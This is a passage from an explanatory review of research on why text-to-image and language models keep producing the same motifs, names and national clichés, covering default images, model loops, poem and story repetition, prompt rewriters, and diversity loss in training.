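Image models always return a picture, even for a word they can't interpret. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what Midjourney produces for such words. They use the term "default images" for pictures that closely resemble each other although their prompts have nothing in common.

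They wrote 130 short prompts that the model was unlikely to know but that someone might plausibly type. These included invented names ("Kirk Kirkson"), misspelt words ("tractoajrte"), web addresses, abbreviations, and ordinary words in Finnish and Tagalog. They looked up each prompt in a search engine for public training data and preferred those that were rare or missing. Midjourney 6.1 then made four images for each prompt, always with the same seed.

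The researchers sorted the 520 results by eye and found ten recurring pictures, including one they named "Lady-Birdhead", a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Women's portraits, birds, clouds, trees and flowers were common, often fused into strange creatures. The recurring pictures were nearly identical largely because the seed was fixed. With other seeds, the same prompt gave different pictures that shared only some of the motifs. Adding familiar words to the prompt usually made the default image disappear.

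To see whether this happens in practice, Simonen and colleagues collected prompts that users had posted in Midjourney's public channels between July 2022 and March 2025. They kept the 189,432 prompts of 25 characters or fewer, which had produced 757,728 images. A program grouped images that looked alike and discarded any group whose prompts shared words or meaning. Just under 5% of the images remained, in 4,715 groups. Typical subjects were a person on an endless staircase or road, a town on a floating island, and what looked like the same person again and again. None of the ten pictures from the first experiment appeared. The 5% is not an estimate for Midjourney as a whole, because most users write longer prompts and the program's thresholds were a matter of judgement.

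The researchers also asked 48 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how satisfied they would be with each of four images, given the prompt. On average, a default image got 2.4 and an image that matched its prompt got 4.6. The highest rating, 4.9, went to a picture for which the researchers had secretly replaced the word "raven" with a nonsense word. It looked almost as if it might contain a raven, which apparently satisfied the raters. There was only one picture per condition, so the ratings may reflect the pictures as much as the conditions, but they suggest that people don't always notice when a model has ignored part of a request.

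The festival request contains only familiar words, so this mechanism doesn't explain its cherry blossom. The mechanism is a bigger problem for users who try to avoid clichés by using an unusual or foreign word, because they may get a picture of a woman with a bird on her head.

### Passing a scene back and forth

Even a slight preference for certain images can add up if one model's output becomes another's input. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, published in *Patterns*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The loop ran for 100 rounds without human intervention. An algorithm had selected 100 starting prompts to be as different from each other as possible, and each ran at seven levels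 of randomness in the descriptions, for 700 runs.

Hintze and colleagues call the images their runs ended with "visual elevator music". One run started with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. Some rounds later the picture showed people reading in a library, which then grew grander until the run ended with a luxurious red room. Other runs, from unrelated starting points, ended with stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palace interiors or city streets at night.

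The researchers sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, but that number depends partly on their judgement, because the method will divide any collection of texts into groups and the researcher has to decide how many are useful. When they analysed each level of randomness separately, they got 15 to 20 groups, more than for all 700 runs together. That could not happen if the runs ended in a fixed set of clearly separate motifs. Some of the groups are also broad, such as sports and action, or food and domestic scenes. The final pictures are better evidence of how narrow the results are, because the same few subjects visibly recur.

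Hintze and colleagues tested other pairs of models, combining four image generators with four describing models, and the runs again ended in clusters of similar images. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the scene changed per round, while the choice of image generator accounted for only 0.2%. The loop therefore tests the describing model at least as much as the image generator.

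Some drift is inevitable in any such loop, because each image has to include details that the text left out, and the next description keeps some of them. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) gives the example of a loop that began with "a happy day" and moved from a wedding photo shoot to a walk in a garden, with every picture fitting the original words. Two models with no bias towards particular subjects would also drift, so the better evidence of bias is that so many runs ended in the same places. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive images were already very similar from about the second round, which shows that each loop soon stops changing much, but not that different loops end up alike.

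An invented example shows how much a loop can magnify a preference. Suppose that in each round a scene has a 3% chance of turning into a lighthouse, and a lighthouse has a 1% chance of turning into something else. After one round, 3 runs in 100 show a lighthouse. After 100 rounds, about 74 do. The final pictures can show which subjects the models favor, but someone who sends a single prompt would get a lighthouse only 3% of the time.

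Unlike the loop, ordinary use also lets people look at the picture and repeat what they wanted. The loop loses the original request after the first round, so a festival poster would stay Japanese only as long as every description happened to mention Japan. The instructions may also have affected the results, since asking for "vivid, artistic terms" could favour storms and cathedrals, and the 50-word limit forced the describer to drop details. The experiment is more relevant to automated systems in which models describe and redraw each other's pictures with nobody checking.

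Hintze suspects that the motifs come largely from the training images, and so from what people like to photograph. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the motif suddenly changed after several hundred rounds in some runs of up to 1,000, but the new one was just as generic.

### Poems and the names of characters

Repetition is easier to measure in text than in images, because a program can count words directly. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight language models (ones anyone can download) write 1.1 million English poems. To keep the results from depending on one wording, they had 19 models each write a request for every one of the 3,720 combinations of 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. All 16 poem-writing models answered every request.

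All 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems. The smallest Ministral 3 model used it in 65%. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Many poems had unrequested titles, and 1,219 of them, from 11 models, were titled "The Weight of Light".

The models could have used far more words than these habits suggest. Even Qwen3 4B, the weakest at rhyming, produced almost 10,000 different pairs of rhyming words. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes in each model's poems, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy rather than incapable.

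The comparison with human poets probably exaggerates the gap. Each model wrote roughly 70,000 poems, more than the human sample contained. A larger collection has more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and accounts for a larger share of the total. The human poems also covered a different mix of subjects and came from the Poetry Foundation, which publishes accomplished poets.

Characters' names are even easier to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 short stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Most of the stories came from tests of ways to reduce repetition. In those written from ordinary prompts, a model's most common name went to between a fifth and a quarter of its named characters on average. Elara and Elias were among the most common names in all four languages.

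Their main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from one model's stories have the same name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of named characters. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 80 have different names, SR is 380 divided by 9,900, or 3.8%. The models averaged 7.3%.

Unlike most studies of this kind, this one has a large human baseline, taken from official name registers. Leo was the most frequent name in both the French stories and the French register, but 16.6% of the characters had it, compared with only 0.7% of the babies. In the other three languages, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most popular in the register. Novelists don't choose names in the same proportions as parents, but readers would notice if one novelist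 called every sixth character Leo. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier work that traced one recurring combination, Elias and a lighthouse, to stories in a model's post-training data.

### Asking a different company's model

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching to another model for new ideas helps less than one would hope. They tested more than 70 models, and report 25 in detail, on 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as asking for a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times.

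The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave identical mottos for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they come from the same company.

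In the best-known result, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map. The map showed two main clusters, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and were more cautious. They collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 more recent models and had a language model label what each compared time to, with some answers offering several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, which ranked the weaver below a sculptor and a pickpocket. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the river reached 90.2% and weaving only 3.3%. The river does dominate, but the second cluster therefore seems to be largely an artefact of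 the map.

The choice of time as a topic also favoured a finding of low variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11 other topics, including love, travel and food, and time was among the three least varied on most of their measures. The similarity threshold is another weakness, because answers to the same request share a subject and a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format can explain only part of the 79%. Jiang and colleagues warn that their comparison with random pairs of answers is only a reference for the scale.

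Neither study asked people for metaphors about time. A river might well be the most common human answer too, since it is an old cliché, but it seems unlikely that 80% of people would choose it, particularly if they had to answer 50 times.

Details vary by model, so switching companies may avoid a particular name or phrase, though not necessarily the river. Gemma 3 models used the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Gemma's most common name in English stories was Tiber, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's was Elias. Some models also repeated themselves more than others. The chance of two characters sharing a name was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano.

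### When the answers vary more

Putting the same object in different settings makes the images somewhat more varied. In the GRADE study, the average diversity score was 0.44 for images from one prompt and 0.57 for images from all six prompts together. Pooling the images cannot lower the score, and it raises the score only if the object's appearance changes with the setting, for example if a cookie looks different in a volcano than at Christmas.

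The amount of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Matthews and Hamilton measured the share of distinct content words that two poems on the same subject had in common. The average was 16% for haiku, the most repetitive form, and 8% for couplets. Two models from different companies began haiku about prison with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models come close to human variety when the request is rare or unusual, but none of their main measurements compares rare requests with common ones.

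Concrete material in the prompt seems to make a larger difference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave the models five pictograms to work into each story in a set order. Without the pictograms, the share of stories that nearly duplicated another rose from 38% to 71%, according to a companion study they cite. In four of the five model families that could take the pictograms either as an image or as a list of words, names varied more with the image. Gemma 3 27B was the exception. For the Qwen models, the image reduced the chance of two characters sharing a name by between 42% and 90%. The researchers suggest that a picture ties the story to specific details, but they did not test this explanation.

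Some of the variety in the metaphors for time came from answers that gave several at once. Of the 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 132 did this, and most of those came from five of the 15 models. Excluding these answers raises the share that compared time to a river to 85% and removes most of the rarer metaphors. The models could produce less obvious metaphors, but mainly when they listed several in one answer.

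The fiction study tested four model families with and without a mode that works through a problem before answering, and the names were no more varied with the mode on.

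## Controlled experiments on where the clichés enter

Repeated sampling shows that a model keeps producing the same few motifs, but not where they come from. The rewriter can add a motif to the prompt, the text encoder can respond to the prompt's language, and the image model can supply a motif from its training. Researchers have tested some of these possibilities in controlled experiments, with the clearest results for the rewriter.

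### What rewriters add to everyday prompts

To see how prompt revision treats different countries, Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", "a couple" and "a family". They call the test set WORLDVIEW. Each prompt appears once in English with no place named, and then in 31 combinations of place and language, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. Finland appears in Finnish and Swedish, and Switzerland in German, French and Italian. The researchers sent all 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and kept the rewritten versions.

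Some of the details that the rewriters add have little to do with the request. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", DALL-E 3's rewriter described a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background. It added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to "an opposition politician in Australia". GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter placed "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings and added a subtle flag motif.

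Urman and colleagues measured these changes with two scores. The markedness score is the distance in meaning between two rewritten prompts, one with a place and one without:

$$CMS = 1-\cos(e_0, e_c)$$

Here e₀ is a list of numbers representing the rewritten version of a prompt that names no place, and e_c represents the rewritten version of the same prompt with a place added. A score of 0 means the two rewritten prompts have the same meaning. The United States had the lowest average on all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland scored 0.47 on DALL-E 3 with prompts in Finnish.

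A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. The comparison also favours English-speaking countries, because the prompts that named no place were in English. Part of Finland's score may come from the Finnish language, but language can't be the whole explanation, because Germany had the third-lowest score with German prompts.

The flattening score is closer to a measure of cliché. It should be high when a rewriter adds the same few words whatever the subject. For each place, the researchers listed the words that the rewriter had added and gave each one a TF-IDF score, a standard measure that is high for words common in one collection and rare in the others. The top words are therefore diagnostic motifs. Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that scores above a fixed threshold. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least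 one of the place's ten highest-scoring words. The flattening score is the average of the two:

$$CFS = \frac{\text{prevalence}+\text{spread}}{2}$$

Suppose a rewriter adds 1,000 different words to the 280 prompts for a mountainous country, and 180 of them pass the threshold. Prevalence is then 0.18. If 252 of the 280 prompts gain "snow", "alpine" or another of the top ten words, spread is 0.90, and the flattening score is 0.54. The real figures for Switzerland and the Nordic countries were close to these, with prevalence between 0.15 and 0.22 and spread between 0.77 and 0.96. The highest flattening score was 0.55, for Finland with Swedish prompts on GPT-Image-1.5.

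The arithmetic mean does not penalise an imbalance between prevalence and spread, because it depends only on their sum. Urman and colleagues say they chose it to do so, since only high values of both together indicate flattening. A country with 0.45 on both would score 0.45, below the mountainous country's 0.54. The geometric mean, which does penalise imbalance, would lower the mountainous country's score to 0.40 and reverse the order. Spread is easier to interpret than the combined score. The spread scores for Switzerland and the Nordic countries mean that at least three prompts in four gained one of ten stock words, even when the subject was advertising or politics.

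Most of the words are predictable. "Snow" and "pine" are among the ten most distinctive words for Finland on all three systems, and "pyramid" ranks first for Egypt on all three. For Mexico, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 added sombreros and mariachi bands. GPT-Image-1.5's top ten for Mexico has neither, but it includes cut-paper banners, Talavera pottery and tacos. Some additions are fairly ordinary, such as scooters and the metro for Taiwan.

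The study did not cover Japan. The closest place it covered is probably Taiwan, and DALL-E 3's top ten for Taiwan include "cherry", presumably for cherry blossom, as well as temple, bamboo and dragon. Even if the study had covered Japan, it might have missed Mount Fuji, because the researchers discarded the names of countries, cities and landmarks such as the Matterhorn.

### The same image model with and without revision

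A rewriter could add clichés, such as pyramids, that the image model would have drawn anyway. To test this, Urman and colleagues took the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and the versions rewritten for GPT-Image-1.5. They gave both versions to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 [dev], two open image models without a rewriter, and kept all settings the same. A vision-language model described every image, and the researchers calculated flattening from the words in the descriptions.

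| Country | SDXL Lightning, original | SDXL Lightning, revised | FLUX.2 [dev], original | FLUX.2 [dev], revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Some of these scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers seem to have added prevalence and spread here instead of averaging them, so these scores can't be compared with those for the rewritten text.

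Flattening rose in all eight comparisons, but the averages depend heavily on the United Kingdom, which accounts for about 80% of the total rise with FLUX.2 and about half with SDXL Lightning. Scores for the United States barely changed.

Counts of single motifs are easier to interpret. With FLUX.2, the word "union", as in Union Jack, appeared in the descriptions of 12% of the British images from original prompts and 40% of those from revised prompts. With SDXL Lightning, it rose from 2% to 18%. Double-decker buses became more common with both models. With FLUX.2, rain went from 0% to 9% of the British images, and deserts went from 0% to 14% of the Australian ones. Only the prompt changed, so the revision caused these increases.

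This may help explain why Zhao and Liu found such prominent flags in British images, although they tested different systems. It doesn't help explain the American flags, which were the most prominent of all. The only words that became significantly more common in the American images were "suburban", "sunrise" and "sunset".

In the table, SDXL Lightning averaged 0.75 without revision, but this does not mean that the image models did most of the flattening themselves, because the score has no natural zero. Any set of images will have some words that are more common in it than elsewhere. For SDXL Lightning's Australian images from original prompts, these included words with no obvious link to Australia, such as "toll", "organ" and "receiver".

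India is the clearest case of an image model producing clichés without the prompt rewriter. Bindis, dhotis and curry were distinctive of the Indian images even when the prompts were not rewritten. The rewriter added others, including marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns of coloured powder on the ground), but the flattening score rose by only 2% to 4%. Switching off rewriting would therefore reduce flattening much less for India than for the United Kingdom.

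The experiment used only one rewriter, the small language model GPT-5.4 nano, and a larger model might add different things. It also had no comparison prompts that were equally long but free of national details. This matters because the markedness score apparently rises with any added detail. The score rose most for the United States with FLUX.2, although those pictures gained almost nothing distinctively American. This problem affects the counts of flags and buses less.

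Urman and colleagues extended the test to Switzerland, where English is not an official language. They compared images from prompts in German, French or Italian, from English prompts ending in "in Switzerland", and from rewritten versions of those English prompts. Rewriting added lederhosen and fondue to the descriptions, while the words that distinguished the translated prompts, such as "billboard" and "stovetop", were unrelated to Switzerland. Lederhosen are more Bavarian and Austrian than Swiss, so this cliché is also inaccurate.

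With SDXL Lightning, the median distance between the Swiss images and images with no place named was 0.78 for revision alone and 0.85 to 0.89 for language and revision together. These numbers are hard to interpret because unrevised English prompts for India already had a median distance of 0.78 in the main test.

For the commercial systems' own images, the evidence is only a correlation. On average, between 33% (GPT-Image-1.5) and 46% (Imagen 4) of the most distinctive words in the image descriptions were also among those in the rewritten prompts. The rest came from the image model or from less distinctive parts of the prompts. Even where the words match, the rewriting may not have caused what appears in the image, since an image model may draw a sari whether or not the prompt mentions one.

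Some image models use a language model as the text encoder, and developers often give it a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, that tells it how to read the user's request and that users never see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that with the default instruction, the prompt "An actor" often produces images of white men, and that changing the instruction makes this less common. The study is about demographic bias, so it doesn't show whether such instructions also affect landmarks and flags.

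### The language of the prompt

The Swiss test found little national imagery from language alone, but other languages have had much stronger effects. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) tested this with prompts such as "A photo of a German woman". The title stands for "surface over semantics", meaning a prompt's language and script over its meaning. Combining 171 cultural identities with "person", "woman" and "man" in three wordings gave 1,539 English prompts, which native speakers translated into 13 other languages, including Japanese. Seven open image models, none newer than 2024, each drew one image per prompt with the same seed, for a total of about 150,000 images.

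A model that followed only the meaning would draw similar German women in every language. The researchers' score compares each image with two averages:

$$SoS = \cos(\bar e_c, e) - \cos(\bar e_l, e)$$

Here e represents the image, ē_c is the average of images of the same identity, and ē_l is the average of images from prompts in the same language. If a Finnish prompt for a German woman gives an image whose similarity is 0.60 to the average image of that identity and 0.70 to the average image from Finnish prompts, the score is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. The negative score means the language influenced the image more than the nationality did.

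On average, six of the seven models followed the language more than the meaning, with negative scores from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for SDXL. The exception was AltDiffusion, which averaged 0.05. Its developers had trained it on most of the languages in the study, but it still followed the language more than the meaning in Finnish, Hindi and Amharic, three of the four languages missing from its training. FLUX.1-dev was especially sensitive to Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

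Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion had a "strong" tendency to follow the surface in at least two languages. But they define "strong" as being in the lowest quarter of all pairs of model and language, so about a quarter of the pairs had to qualify however small the effect was.

When Finnish prompts asked only for a person of a particular nationality, one Stable Diffusion model drew trees in more than 68% of its images, often as part of a snowy forest. Stable Diffusion 3 used an arid or sandy setting in more than 20% of its images from Amharic prompts. AltDiffusion put a sari in over 16% of its images from Hindi prompts, whatever nationality the prompt named.

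Prompts in an unfamiliar language can lead a model to add imagery unrelated to the language's speakers, as well as clichés about them. Kandinsky 3 often added butterflies and dreamlike scenes when prompted in Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Amharic. These resemble the default images that Midjourney produces for words it can't interpret. The word "blood" appeared in the descriptions of nearly a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's images from Chinese prompts.

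Holtermann and colleagues examined the text encoder to see where the effect arises. An encoder processes the prompt in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The researchers passed the output of every fourth layer directly to the image model. In both models they tested, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3, the influence of the language was slight in the early layers and grew in later ones. In Kandinsky 3, this influence weakened from layer 20 onward for European languages but kept growing for most Asian ones.

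The researchers suggest that an encoder with too little training in a language falls back on surface cues, and that later layers amplify them. The low early scores are weak evidence for this, because images made from early layers are often little more than visual noise, which can't resemble Finland more than Germany. The divergence between European and Asian languages in Kandinsky 3 is better evidence, since it appears in later layers, where the pictures are clearer.

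Commercial systems may avoid some of this. In the WORLDVIEW data, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 always returned the rewritten prompt in English, so their image models presumably received only English. GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter left 52.6% of its prompts in languages other than English. A festival request in Japanese might therefore reach the image model in English on one service and in Japanese on another.

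### Tuning image models for higher scores

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, measured how preference tuning affects the variety of an image model's output. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one of two automatic scores, which predict either how beautiful people would find an image or which image they would prefer.

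Two established tuning methods, ReFL and DRaFT, raised the beauty score but made the images much more alike and less faithful to their prompts. A third, DDPO, quickly reduced variety without reaching the same beauty scores. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem, with tuned models converging on traits such as uniform styles and widespread overexposure.

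How much variety a model loses depends on the tuning method as well as the score. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues limited how often each method could use the beauty score. Their own method and an existing one reached similar scores, 7.87 and 7.80, but the average difference between images was 0.53 for theirs and 0.24 for the existing method, on a scale where 0 means identical. The existing method's images also matched their prompts far less well, so some of the lost variety came from pictures that no longer showed what the user had asked for.

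This is good evidence that optimizing for such a score can narrow a model's output, and it fits the lower variety of newer models in the GRADE study. But the researchers deliberately optimized an old model very heavily, and a commercial developer would probably stop sooner. They also didn't test prompts about countries, and a model can lose variety, for example by overexposing every poster, without necessarily producing more cultural clichés such as torii gates.

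### Where language models lose variety

Prompt rewriters are language models, so if the range of what language models write narrows, the range of images could narrow too. This narrowing is easier to study in language models because a few developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. After learning from a vast collection of text, a model usually goes through post-training. It first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and then practises tasks that earn a reward (reinforcement learning).

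In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through these stages. At each stage, they collected 16 answers to every prompt, on 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3's versions include "Think", which reasons in writing before it answers, and "Instruct", which answers directly. The table shows how much the variety of answers changed at each stage, in percentage points, with the original model's variety set at 100.

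| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions ended up with about a third of the original variety, but they lost it at different stages. The example answers for Think came from only two other language models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the makeup of the training data affects when the loss occurs. Their comparison supports this only in part, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned copy of Think. Instruct regained about 40% of the variety Think had lost, but the broader examples or the extra round of training may have caused the recovery.

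Versions that skipped the first two stages and went directly to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original model's variety, but GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, rated their stories no better than the original model's. It chose stories from Think and Instruct over the original model's more than 97% of the time. For those two versions, 16 stories written from one prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the original model. No version in the study improved the stories without making them more alike.

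Think's stories became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. Their score for variety in vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A writer who compares drafts by their phrasing could overlook this convergence. Preventing Think from reasoning before it answered did not restore the lost variety, apart from a slight increase in stories, so the narrowing seems to be in the trained model itself.

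Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it, the reverse of what happened to Think. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can even increase variety. The study tested four small models on questions from three large opinion surveys. For three of the models, two answers to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two real respondents' answers did. After enough fine-tuning on real people's answers, the ratio was close to 1 for all four.

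Supervised fine-tuning plausibly brings the variety of a model's output closer to that of its training examples, and thousands of survey respondents are more varied than two language models. No one has tested this directly by training the same model on stories by two authors and on equally good stories by two thousand. Survey answers are also short, while stories can resemble each other in many more ways.

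### Tracing the lighthouse keeper

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety disappears, but not which stories take over. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched the training data for one recurring story. They gave four models five nearly identical requests, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini and the 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3.

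Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper", "clockmaker", "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and all four models used it. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The names varied more by company. Gemini strongly preferred Elias, GPT preferred Mara and Olmo preferred Elara.

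Human writers don't favor lighthouse keepers to this extent, so their taste alone doesn't explain the pattern. The table shows how often each word appears per million words. The last two columns cover only the fiction in Olmo 3's training data, which Hamilton and Mimno could search because the Allen Institute publishes it.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in initial training data | Fiction in post-training data |
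|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

The two names appear much more often in the post-training stories than in novels, but far less often than in the models' own stories. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053, or just under 4%, contained at least one of the 11 words. The list includes "baker", "mayor" and "librarian", so many of these stories may not involve a lighthouse. The share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

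Hamilton and Mimno counted words, and no one has retrained Olmo 3 without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappear. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe this work as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the data cannot explain how often the models use them. Something in training must have amplified a small minority of the examples.

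Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content. Many of the post-training stories were fan fiction or contained crude jokes and sex, so a quiet tale about a lighthouse keeper may have been among the safest examples left. Another possible explanation is that raters prefer familiar answers. The preference data could partly test this, because each pair contains an accepted and a rejected answer. If lighthouses were more common in the accepted stories, preference tuning would tend to favour them directly. However, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted stories.

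Even a successful tracing would not show where the pattern began. Much of Olmo 3's post-training data comes from other language models, which may already have often used the name Elara. The name is almost absent from the published novels, so Olmo 3 seems unlikely to have learned it mainly from human authors.

### Stages that no experiment has separated

The rewriter is the only stage whose effect on national clichés researchers have measured while holding the image model constant. It had almost no effect for the United States but increased Union Jacks by 28 percentage points for the United Kingdom. The prompt-language study also changed one thing at a time, but it compared finished models. It shows that the prompt's language can add snow or saris to images, but not whether the image model's training pictures or the encoder's poor handling of the language matters more.

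The source of a cliché is even harder to isolate when an image model receives an unrevised English prompt. A bindi may come from the training photographs, the wording of their captions, or later tuning. The GRADE comparison suggests that early Stable Diffusion models largely reproduced the proportions in their training images, but it covered everyday objects, not countries. No one seems to have counted national motifs in the same image model before and after preference tuning.

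The percentages for Olmo 3 can't fill this gap, because they describe one family of language models, and the order of the losses differed even within that family. But rewriters have usually gone through similar post-training, so the percentages raise the question of whether a rewriter that adds pyramids to Egyptian prompts learned to do so from the original text collection or during post-training. The original and final versions of Olmo 3 are public, so researchers could have each rewrite the WORLDVIEW prompts for the same image model and compare how often pyramids appear.

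## Why training and guidance favour the expected image, in theory

Theory can predict which motifs each stage of an image model should make more common, even where experiments have not separated the stages' effects. The predicted effects differ, and not all of them make cherry blossom more common.

### Copying the captions

An image model first learns from pictures paired with captions. Suppose that 40% of the pictures with "Japan" in the caption show an ordinary street, 30% an office, 25% cherry blossom and 5% Mount Fuji. In a simplified version of training, the model gives each motif a probability q(x), and training lowers the loss

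$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log q(x)$$

where p(x) is the motif's real share. A model that gives the four motifs their real shares has a loss of 1.22. One that treats all four as equally likely has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives streets 70% and the others 10% each has a loss of 1.52. No set of probabilities does better than the real shares, so a perfectly trained model copies them. Diffusion models learn to remove noise instead of assigning probabilities to motifs, but a perfect noise remover would reproduce the same shares.

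Skobelev and colleagues prove a limit on how much the variety of a nearly perfect model's outputs can differ from that of its data. They measure variety by the chance that two outputs match, which is 31.5% for the shares above. The model's chance of a match can differ from this figure by at most the square root of its excess loss, so a model whose loss is 0.01 above the minimum is off by at most ten percentage points. Errors from limited data can push the variety up or down. Training of this kind therefore has no built-in tendency towards sameness, but it reproduces any imbalance in the captions.

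We can expect an imbalance because people tend to name the country when it is the point of the picture. Someone who photographs a new desk in an Osaka office writes about the desk, while a tourist under a flowering tree writes "Spring in Japan". Suppose the web holds 10,000 photographs of streets in Japan, 7,500 of offices, 500 of cherry blossom and 100 of Mount Fuji. If captions name the country for 4% of the street and office pictures and half of the blossom and Fuji pictures, then 400 street, 300 office, 250 blossom and 50 Fuji pictures have "Japan" in the caption, which matches the shares above. Blossom makes up less than 3% of all the photographs but 25% of those captioned "Japan". These rates are invented, and finding the real ones would take a large set of photographs with known locations.

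Developers' choices can add to the imbalance. Goree notes that Stable Diffusion learned from web images selected for beauty based on user ratings, which probably favoured pictures of blossom over pictures of offices. Captions written by a language model, like those for Lens, may not solve the problem. Unless it has other information, such a model can name the country only when something in the picture identifies it. It would describe a plain office in Osaka as an office, which would tie the word "Japan" even more closely to visible symbols.

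Copying fits the GRADE results for early Stable Diffusion models, but it can't explain output that is less varied than the data.

### What guidance does to the proportions

Guidance works by comparing two predictions. At every step, the model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then moves from the prediction without the prompt towards the one with it, and goes past it:

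$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{with}}-\varepsilon_{\text{without}})$$

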